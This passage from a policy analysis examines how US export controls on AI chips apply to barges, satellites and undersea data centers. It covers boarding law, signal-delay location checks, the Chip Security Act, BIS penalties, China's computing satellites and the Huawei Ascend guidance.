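| Sale | Seller checks the buyer and its parent | Seller also checks the owner and charterer | Seller also checks who will control the satellite |
| Shipment | Customs at both ends | Customs at the last port only | Customs on the way to the factory and launch site |
| Installation | BIS can visit, usually with the host government's agreement | BIS can visit the shipyard; at sea it needs consent | BIS can visit the factory before launch |
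| Operation | Local police and courts | Flag state, and the operator's home country | State of registry, and the operator's home country |
| Resupply | Ordinary deliveries | Supply boats and port calls | New launches |
| Communications | Usually many cable routes | Satellite links, or a cable near the coast | Radio licences and ground stations |
| Disposal | Easy to resell the chips | Easy to resell once another boat collects them | Chips normally burn up in the atmosphere |

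Chips on a barge remain easy to remove. The 125 servers that hold 1,000 H100s weigh about 16 tonnes, a modest load for a supply boat. An inspection of the barge is therefore weak evidence of where its chips will be three months later.

Suppliers can exert some influence by withholding spare parts, but this works slowly. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty GPUs and GPU memory had interrupted one of its training runs 220 times in 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. If every fault required a new chip, a barge with 1,000 H100s would need about 90 a year. The real number is probably lower, because many faults clear after a restart. Even at the higher rate, a barge that received no replacements would still have about three-quarters of its H100s after three years.

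### Boarding a foreign ship

On the high seas, a ship is normally under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship only in a few situations, such as when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy or slave trading or has no nationality. A suspected export violation is not one of these situations. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts these rules as customary law.

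The flag therefore matters much more for boarding than for licensing. If a barge is registered in Liberia, the US Coast Guard needs Liberia's consent to board it at sea. The two countries have had a boarding agreement since 2004, under which Liberia is deemed to consent if it doesn't reply within two hours. But the agreement covers weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials, which would not normally include commercial AI servers, so the United States would have to make a special request. Liberia might well agree, since it has little reason to protect a barge that has probably never been there.

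Enforcement is easier when a ship is in port, because the local government can let BIS officers on board or detain the ship under its own laws. BIS cannot do either alone, and a barge that receives fuel and parts by boat can go years without entering a port where the government would help BIS.

Insurers can also apply pressure. Twelve mutual insurers cover about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage against liability claims, and many ports turn away ships without such cover. An insurer that learned of a violation might cancel the policy. Insurers don't usually ask what a ship's computers are doing, so their main worry would be sanctions or the risk of breaching General Prohibition Ten by dealing with illegally moved chips.

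In 2020 the United States obtained about 1.1 million barrels of Iranian fuel from four tankers bound for Venezuela without boarding them by force. It got a court order against the cargo and pressured the shipowners, who handed the fuel over. That worked because the owners had other ships and business to protect. A company that owned one barge carrying AI chips and served only Chinese customers would have less to lose.

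### What oil tankers show about tracking ships

Large ships on international voyages must carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position to prevent collisions. The system relies on the crew to report honestly. Tankers carrying Iranian, Russian or Venezuelan oil often switch the transponder off or broadcast a false position.

Analysts can still find many ships that hide their location. In late 2025 the tanker *Skipper* broadcast a position off Guyana while satellite images showed it loading at a Venezuelan terminal. It also flew Guyana's flag, but Guyana said the ship was not on its register. American forces boarded and seized the tanker in December 2025 under a court warrant. The false flag made the boarding easier to justify, because a ship sailing under a false nationality loses the protection of a flag state.

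A floating data center would be easier to find than a tanker because it has little reason to travel and gives off megawatts of heat. If its operator needed to attract customers and arrange regular deliveries, hiding it would make both harder.

Oil tankers show that finding ships is only part of the problem. Governments and analysts have identified hundreds of tankers that evade sanctions, and most have continued to sail, often with obscure insurers and frequent changes of flag. Tracking a barge would also reveal less about the location of its chips than tracking a tanker reveals about its oil. Two tankers need many hours side by side to transfer a cargo of crude, while a supply boat could collect a few dozen servers during an ordinary visit.

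### Why nobody can inspect a chip in orbit

Once a satellite is in orbit, nobody can open it and count the GPUs. In 2024 a spacecraft built by the Japanese company Astroscale came within about 15 metres of an old rocket stage and photographed it. A similar craft could check a satellite's shape and radiators but could not read the labels on the chips inside.

Countries also have no legal right to inspect each other's satellites. The Outer Space Treaty provides for visits to other countries' stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not to satellites in orbit. The country of registry keeps jurisdiction over a satellite, so another country could not lawfully seize it even if it had the equipment to do so.

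BIS would have to count a satellite's chips before launch. That count should stay accurate, since nobody can remove chips from a satellite or secretly add more. For most satellites, a factory check is therefore a better guide to where the chips will be in three years than an inspection on a barge is for chips at sea. After launch, officers could visit the control room and ask for customer records to learn who is supposed to be using the chips, though they would depend on the operator's honesty.

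### Launches, radio licences and ground stations

Satellites are difficult to hide. Just over 300 orbital launches took place worldwide in 2025, about half of them by SpaceX and most of the rest by China. The US Space Force tracks objects as small as about 10 centimetres across and publishes the orbits of most of them. A computing satellite with large solar arrays and radiators would be much bigger.

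A launch company also has good reason to learn about its payload, because a fault in it could destroy the rocket. The company needs to know the satellite's mass, batteries and owner, usually many months before launch. It can't work out from these details how many GPUs are inside, but BIS could ask launch companies to find out. The Federal Aviation Administration already consults other departments when it reviews a payload.

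These checks can fail. In December 2017 the FCC refused to license four tiny satellites that the American start-up Swarm Technologies wanted to launch, because they might be too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them from India the next month anyway, and the launch company did not stop it. The FCC found out within weeks. It could not bring the satellites back, but it could punish Swarm, which needed FCC licences for the rest of its network. Swarm later agreed to pay $900,000.

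Ground stations give governments a continuing form of control over satellites. A satellite has to receive commands and return results, and most operators do this by radio through antennas that need a licence from the host country. In 2020 the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation decided not to renew its contracts with Chinese customers, which meant China would lose access to an antenna site in Western Australia.

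China has other stations, so this was more an inconvenience than a shutdown. A private operator with no national network would find a lost station harder to replace. Laser links may weaken this control because they do not require a radio frequency licence. The receiving telescope still needs a site, but a small telescope on a private roof is much less conspicuous than a field of antennas.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

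Researchers have proposed making chips prove where they are. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne describe a method that works roughly as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and returns it.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

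maximum distance = speed of light × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the request was sent, and processing takes no time, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the sender. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer, unless someone extracts the secret key and answers from another place.

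This works well for a data center in Malaysia with a trusted server nearby. It works less well for a barge, which usually communicates through satellites and has no trusted server close by.

| Connection | Typical or shortest round trip | The chip must be within |
|---|---|---|
| Cable to a nearby server | 2 milliseconds | 300 km |
| Barge using low-orbit internet satellites | 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km |
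| Barge using a geostationary satellite | 480 milliseconds | 72,000 km, so anywhere on Earth |
| Ground station to a chip 550 km overhead | 3.7 milliseconds | 550 km |

Suppose chips reported to be on a barge off Norway respond to a server in Oslo in 40 milliseconds. They cannot be in Beijing, about 7,000 kilometres away, but they could be in Urumqi in western China, about 5,200 kilometres away. Repeating the test when the barge passes near a trusted server, on the coast or on another ship, could narrow down their location.

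The method works well for a chip in orbit if the ground station communicates with the satellite directly. When the satellite passes over a station in Texas, a reply within 3.7 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 550 kilometres of the station, and so not in China. The delay should then rise to about 18 milliseconds as the satellite reaches the horizon. The method still works as the satellite moves, because anyone can calculate its position in advance. But the result is of limited use, because the satellite's location was never much in doubt and signal delay doesn't show who is renting the chips.

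In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that locates chips partly by measuring the delay in their communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to install it, so it can help an honest operator prove where its chips are, but smugglers will leave it off.

Some enforcement veterans doubt that the technology is ready. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent quoted in Export Compliance Daily (2025), expected many false alarms that BIS would have to investigate. He preferred paperwork and more end-use checks. A barge would probably cause more false alarms than a building, since bad weather or a switch between satellites could lengthen the signal delay even if no chip had moved.

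### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location check. The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips.

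The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but the software it already offers makes Foster's account plausible, at least for chips on land.

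The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on chips exported, reexported or transferred "to or within a foreign country" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman objects that the bill provides for "periodic" rather than surprise inspections, so an operator could prepare for them.

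The requirement refers to a foreign country, so read literally it would not apply to chips that an American company launches from Florida, and it might not apply to chips shipped straight to the high seas. Nvidia would probably still build the same mechanism into every chip of a given model, because making two versions would cost more. But an operator might not have to keep it switched on.

The bill also describes one kind of inspection that takes place at the user's "approved destination". An inspector could reach a barge if its licence named a position or a port. For a satellite, the Commerce Department would have to use one of the other methods, such as signals or company statements.

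Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval lawmakers needed to attach three export control bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since it was among three chip bills under discussion in November. Congress had not published the final text by 4 December, so the act's wording on foreign countries could still change.

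### Penalties and other tools

Anyone who deliberately breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent, up to about $374,000 per violation (as adjusted in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a transaction of 1,000 H100s worth $30 million, the civil penalty could reach $60 million.

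BIS's annual report puts civil and criminal penalties in its cases at about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment. Kessler also cited settlements with the American software company Cadence and the German company Bosch. These companies have strong reasons to pay because they do a lot of business in the United States, but a barge operator with one asset and no American bank account could ignore a penalty.

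Against such an operator, BIS would do better to cut off supplies. It has several ways to do this:

- BIS can put the company on the Entity List.
- A denial order bars the company from taking part in transactions in items subject to the EAR, and others from supplying it. BIS can issue a temporary one for 180 days without a hearing, and renew it.
- The Unverified List names companies that BIS could not check. Suppliers lose the use of licence exceptions for them.
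- BIS and customs officers can detain or seize goods on their way out of the United States. BIS reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures in the 2025 fiscal year.

The Unverified List suits a barge operator that refuses inspectors, because BIS can list the operator without proving that any chips are missing. Listing a satellite operator just because nobody can visit its hardware would make little sense. For satellites, BIS would need to decide what else counts as a successful check, such as a factory inspection before launch and regular access to customer records.

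Slow enforcement weakens all these penalties. The Inspector General found that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. Many low-orbit satellites last about five years, so the hardware could burn up before BIS closes the case against its operator.

Renting out access to chips is particularly hard to police, at sea or anywhere else. Inspectors can notice a server missing from a rack, but the only evidence of a forbidden customer is a contract and network traffic, both of which the operator controls. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions how the government will measure whether its new licensing and remote-access requirements work.

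### Do these sites weaken control or concentrate it?

Few researchers have written specifically about chip controls at sea or in orbit. Most of the arguments come from older work on offshore servers and newer work on computing power.

People have hoped since the early days of the internet that servers outside national territory would escape regulation. In 2000, a company called HavenCo began offering hosting from Sealand, a wartime fort about seven miles off the English coast, and promised customers freedom from almost all national laws. After Google patented a floating data center, Swanson (2011) examined in *Google Sets Sail* whether server farms at sea could escape government control. Del Complex's fictional barges later applied the idea to AI.

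The most serious version of this argument concerns inspections. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that governments could check compliance with agreed limits on AI training by having chips keep records of their work and letting inspectors examine a sample of the chips. Inspectors can't sample chips in orbit, and on the high seas they need permission from the ship's operator or flag state. The Megaspeed case supports this worry because the alleged shortage of about 50,000 GPUs came to light through an inventory of the company's sites.

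Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can control AI chips partly because so few companies make them. A barge or satellite depends on the same few chip companies as a data center on land, and a satellite also needs a rocket, a radio licence and a ground station. Discussing HavenCo in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), Goldsmith and Wu similarly argued that governments can regulate an offshore service through the domestic companies it depends on.

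HavenCo's history mostly supports them. It relied on network links to the mainland, found few customers, and failed within a few years. Britain had also extended its territorial sea to 12 miles in 1987, which put HavenCo's fort inside British waters. But HavenCo is weak evidence about how a well-funded AI company would fare, because it collapsed mainly for commercial reasons before any government seriously tried to close it.

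The smuggling estimates are a reason not to rely too heavily on the small number of suppliers for enforcement. Nvidia dominated the market throughout 2024 and 2025, yet hundreds of thousands of chips probably still reached China through resellers. Having one manufacturer helps only if someone tracks the chips after the first sale. Tracking them is no easier on a barge than in a warehouse, and probably harder, because the chips are just as portable and no local authority is watching.

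The argument from concentration is stronger for satellites. A smuggler who wants to resell chips has no use for them in orbit, and a company that wants to run them there needs help from several regulated businesses. The remaining risk is that a forbidden customer rents the chips from the ground.

Concentration could make that risk harder to detect. With Megaspeed, BIS could compare Nvidia's sales records with what was in the data centers, and Singapore's authorities could help. SpaceX plans to launch and run its own computing satellites, and it already has its own ground stations. The government would have only one company to ask who was using the chips, and very few others could verify the answer.

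## Chips and operators that US rules do not reach

All the controls described so far depend on a connection to the United States: a chip made with US technology, a supplier that wants to keep doing business with American companies, or an operator with staff or customers there. A Chinese company that launches Chinese chips on a Chinese rocket has few such connections.

### Where US jurisdiction ends

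A chip above the 3A090 limits can fall outside the foreign direct product rule only if neither its designer nor its factory uses the specified American technology. Chinese chip factories still use a lot of American equipment, much of it bought before the controls of October 2022.

Weaker chips more easily fall outside the rules, because the AI-chip version of the direct product rule does not apply below the performance limits. A small image processor that a Chinese company makes for its own satellites is probably outside US jurisdiction, unless a company such as Huawei is involved. A special footnote to Huawei's Entity List entry extends the direct product rule to many ordinary goods made for Huawei.

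US jurisdiction over a chip does not depend on the operator's nationality. A Chinese company that runs smuggled H100s is using chips that are subject to the EAR, but the US government has few ways to make it stop. Under the chip rules, a Norwegian company could rent out a barge full of chips made without any American technology to anyone, but nobody seems to make competitive AI chips that way yet.

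### China's computing satellites

In May 2025, ADA Space, a satellite company in Chengdu, launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which it developed with Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou. China in Space's *ADA Space Eyes Launching 2,800 AI Satellites* also links them to Star Compute, ADA Space's own plan for 2,800 satellites. Together, the 12 satellites can perform up to about 5,000 trillion operations per second. If these are 8-bit operations, that is as much as two or three H100s.

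ADA Space launched eight more satellites on 14 October 2026. *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* (Deng, 2026) reports that 2,400 of the planned 2,800 satellites would run AI models and 400 would train them. The company expects to have about 1,000 in orbit before 2030 and the rest before 2035. *国星宇航“星算”计划 03 组卫星下线、近期择机发射，目标 2800 颗算力卫星组网* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the company completed another five satellites on 13 November and planned to launch them soon.

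The company plans to launch its first 100 satellites by 2028, which would leave about 900 for the following year or two. China's economic planning agency approved 60 satellites in February 2025, and the company needs further approvals for the rest.

The October satellites are much more powerful than the first group. ACN Newswire's *CAICT Tests Confirm Adaspace's In-Orbit Training World Record* (2026), a company announcement, puts the constellation's total at nearly 50,000 trillion operations per second. One satellite, Libra, provides 32,000 trillion of them at 8 bits. Its TPP is therefore 256,000, equal to about 16 H100s, or eight if the company counts skipped zeros as Nvidia does in its advertising. The whole constellation equals about 25 H100s if all the figures refer to 8-bit operations. A single SpaceX satellite with 72 Rubin GPUs would have about 25 times the computing power of all ADA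 Space's current satellites combined.

Libra trained an AI model continuously for 45 minutes and 33 seconds during a single orbit. If it ran at 40 per cent of its rated speed, it performed about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one 600,000th of the number Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4. The test is evidence that the cooling and the software work, but it does not show that China can train large models in orbit.

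If all 2,800 satellites matched Libra, they would have the computing power of about 45,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China almost 15 times as much by the end of 2025. Later satellites will probably be faster than Libra, but for now smuggling adds far more to China's computing power.

The announcement does not identify the maker of Libra's chips. More is known about a Three-Body satellite that launched on 24 July 2026 with a GPU from MetaX, a chip designer in Shanghai. *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (汪 and 盛, 2026) reports that one purpose of the flight was to check that the GPU works reliably in orbit, and that Zhejiang Lab wants about 1,000 satellites by around 2032. Shanghai has announced a separate network of about the same size (上观新闻, *太空多了颗“上海芯”！力箭一号“一箭五星”发射成功，国产GPU算力入轨*, 2026).

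The MetaX GPU could still fall under US jurisdiction even though Chinese reports call it domestic. In 2024 Reuters reported that MetaX had given TSMC a weakened design so that the Taiwanese company could keep making MetaX's chips without breaking US rules. MetaX may have used a Chinese factory for the chip in orbit, but that factory probably has American equipment too.

Some Chinese satellites may also carry Nvidia chips. Suppose a company in Chengdu gets H200s for a data center under BIS's January 2026 policy and then builds them into a satellite. The chips would still be subject to the EAR, and changing their end use within China would be an in-country transfer that needs a licence. BIS could refuse the licence, but it would first have to learn of the plan.

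US restrictions on radiation-hardened chips add little to US influence. MERICS's *Orbital geopolitics* describes China as basically self-sufficient in these chips, though behind the leading Western companies. Computing satellites in low orbit can also mostly do without such chips.

### Undersea data centers off Hainan and Shanghai

China's undersea data centers are closer to ordinary commercial projects. HiCloud, which specialises in them, lowered its first full-size module into the sea off Lingshui, on the island of Hainan, in 2023. In February 2025 it added a module with more than 400 servers. Chinese state media reported that it could answer 7,000 questions per second with a model from the AI company DeepSeek. HiCloud originally talked of installing 100 modules at the site.

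A larger site off Shanghai's Lingang district began operating in May 2026. It has a capacity of 24 megawatts, according to China Money Network's *China’s First Wind-Powered Underwater Datacenter Revolutionizes Energy Efficiency* (2026), and belongs to a joint project of HiCloud and the state-owned China Communications Construction. *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source* (Knapp, 2026) reports that the site has 2,000 servers. They are 10 metres below the surface and get power from a nearby wind farm. The developers have signed an agreement to work towards 500 megawatts.

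Neither site provides much of China's computing capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in China, about 1,000 times the capacity of the Lingang site. Published descriptions of the undersea sites give their power or number of servers but generally not the make of the chips.

Being at sea does not change the chips' status under the EAR. The Lingang site is a little over six miles from Shanghai, well inside China's territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles (almost 14 ordinary miles). Sending an H100 there therefore counts as sending it to China, and BIS would assess the licence application as it would for a building in Shanghai.

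### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

The United States claims authority over advanced Chinese chips even if they never leave China. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, published on 13 May 2025, warns companies everywhere against using them. It names three of Huawei's AI processors, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It also covers any other chip above the 3A090 limits from a company that is located or headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is there.

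The legal argument has four steps:

1. The chip is probably subject to the EAR, because its designer used American software or technology, or its factory used equipment derived from American technology.
2. The designer therefore probably needed a licence to send the design to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chips. A licence may also have been necessary because a company on the Entity List took part.
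3. If nobody obtained these licences, making the chip involved a violation.
4. General Prohibition Ten then bars anyone who knows of the violation from using or dealing in the chip.

The argument applies wherever the chip is now, because the suspected violation happened on the ground, before any launch. The launch exclusion therefore does not protect an operator that later puts the chip in a satellite. The argument also covers a chip on a barge on the high seas, where BIS has much trouble applying the definitions of a reexport and an in-country transfer.

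The first step is the weakest because BIS only presumes that the chips depend on American technology, and in court it would have to prove this for the chip in question. It has good evidence for some chips. In October 2024 the research company TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a processor made by TSMC, whose factories depend on American tools. For chips from Chinese factories, this will become harder to prove as those factories replace their American equipment.

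BIS advises buyers to ask their supplier whether both the design files and the finished chips had the necessary authorisation. A buyer who does not ask can hardly claim ignorance, since BIS has publicly warned that a violation is likely. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, stresses that the notice went to companies abroad as well as in the United States. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concludes that BIS was in effect requiring a licence for any use of the chips. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* says the ordinary licence exceptions do not help, because General Prohibition Ten needs its own waiver. BIS promised not to penalise companies that obtain a chip only to test or dismantle it.

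BIS soon softened its public wording, though its legal argument stayed the same. Its press release at first stated that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Within days, BIS replaced this with a warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models. The new wording is easier to defend and closer to the guidance itself, which refers throughout to likelihoods.

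China's commerce ministry replied on 19 May that the change had not made the measure any less discriminatory. Two days later it warned that anyone who carried out the American measure or helped to do so could be violating China's law against foreign sanctions. A company with business in both countries could therefore face penalties in China for giving up Ascend chips and in the United States for keeping them.

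An incident in Malaysia suggests that the guidance can affect countries that need American chips. On 19 May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would run a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend processors. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later without explaining why, so American pressure is only a plausible guess. Companies in China have kept buying Ascend chips in large numbers, and BIS does not seem to have publicly penalised anyone for using them.

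### What Americans may not do

Section 744.6 of the EAR applies to US persons rather than to chips. It covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone physically in the United States. An American engineer who works for a subsidiary incorporated in Norway is therefore a US person, even though the subsidiary is not.

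These people need a licence to give certain kinds of support, even if no item involved is subject to the EAR. Support includes shipping goods, arranging a deal and working under an employment contract. The rule applies when the person knows the support is for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or the military intelligence services of China, Russia or some other countries.

An American could therefore help ADA Space run a weather model on Libra without a licence under this section. But an American who helped LandSpace, the company that launched ADA Space's October satellites, to build or operate its rockets would need BIS's permission, because the EAR's definition of missiles includes space launch vehicles and the missile provision covers Country Group D:4, which includes China. They would probably need the State Department's permission too.

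Since October 2022 the section has also restricted American support for making advanced chips in China. After BIS announced this, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there, and some Chinese chip companies moved American employees out of affected jobs. The section probably affects computing at sea or in orbit mainly by slowing down the factories that could supply chips free of American technology. It has no effect on a project run entirely by non-US persons.

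### Export rules in Europe and East Asia

The United States can also rely on the export controls of allied countries, which are home to most of the companies essential to making advanced chips. These countries mostly start from the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on arms and civilian goods with military uses. Russia is a member and can block additions, so the US limits on AI chips are not on those lists. The Wassenaar measure for computers counts 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for weapons simulations but much less for AI.

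The European Union requires authorisation to take listed goods out of its customs territory. In November 2025 it added some advanced computing chips and assemblies to its list, with limits that differ from the American ones. A listed server shipped from Rotterdam to a barge on the high seas leaves the customs territory even if it never reaches another country.

Japan's and South Korea's export controls focus less on finished AI chips. Japan's best-known recent measure, from July 2023, covers 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, but the main limits on selling it to China are US controls, which BIS applies to Korean factories through the foreign direct product rule.

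Taiwan's law could matter most for a barge. Under the EAR, a shipment directly from Taiwan to a Chinese-chartered barge on the high seas may be neither a reexport nor an in-country transfer, so BIS might have no clear power to stop it. The shipment is still an export from Taiwan, and Taiwanese officials could stop it if the chip or the buyer is on one of their lists. Taiwan requires export permits for strategic high-tech commodities, and its list of these is based largely on the EU's. In June 2025 it also added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted companies.

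All four systems control spacecraft as goods and the electronic transfer of listed technology. None appears to have an equivalent of the American vessel rule for AI servers, or a rule on renting out computing power. A European operator with no American technology could probably rent chips in orbit to a commercial customer in Shanghai without an export licence for the rental.

### How much of the limit comes from location

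One way to judge the effect of location is to move the server while keeping the chip and operator the same. Suppose a Chinese company with Chinese staff and mostly Chinese suppliers runs Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

| Where the chips are | Does the US claim jurisdiction? | What the US could do in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Building in Chengdu | Yes, under the Ascend guidance | Restrict the company's remaining American supplies |
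| Seabed off Shanghai | Yes | The same |
| Chinese satellite | Yes | The same, and put pressure on any foreign ground stations |
| Chinese barge on the high seas | Yes | The same, and put pressure on foreign ports, suppliers and insurers |
| Building in Malaysia | Yes | The same, and ask the Malaysian government for help |

The limit on US export controls here comes almost entirely from the chip's origin and the operator's independence from American business. The chips in Chengdu are already about as far out of reach as they can be, and moving them to the seabed off Shanghai would not change that. Moving them into orbit would protect them from physical seizure, but BIS was not going to seize them in Chengdu either.

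A barge on the high seas would be a worse place for the company than its own country, because the barge might depend on foreign ports and insurers that want to stay on good terms with the United States. A satellite has the same weakness if its operator needs antennas abroad, though China's own stations would reduce that dependence.

Location could matter more for foreign customers of Chinese satellites, but probably still not much. A company in Brazil can rent time on Libra without importing any Chinese hardware, so customs officers would have no shipment to notice. If Libra contained Ascend chips, BIS could argue that the company was violating General Prohibition Ten by using them. But the company could also rent Ascend chips in Chengdu over the internet, usually with more bandwidth, and its position under the guidance would be the same.
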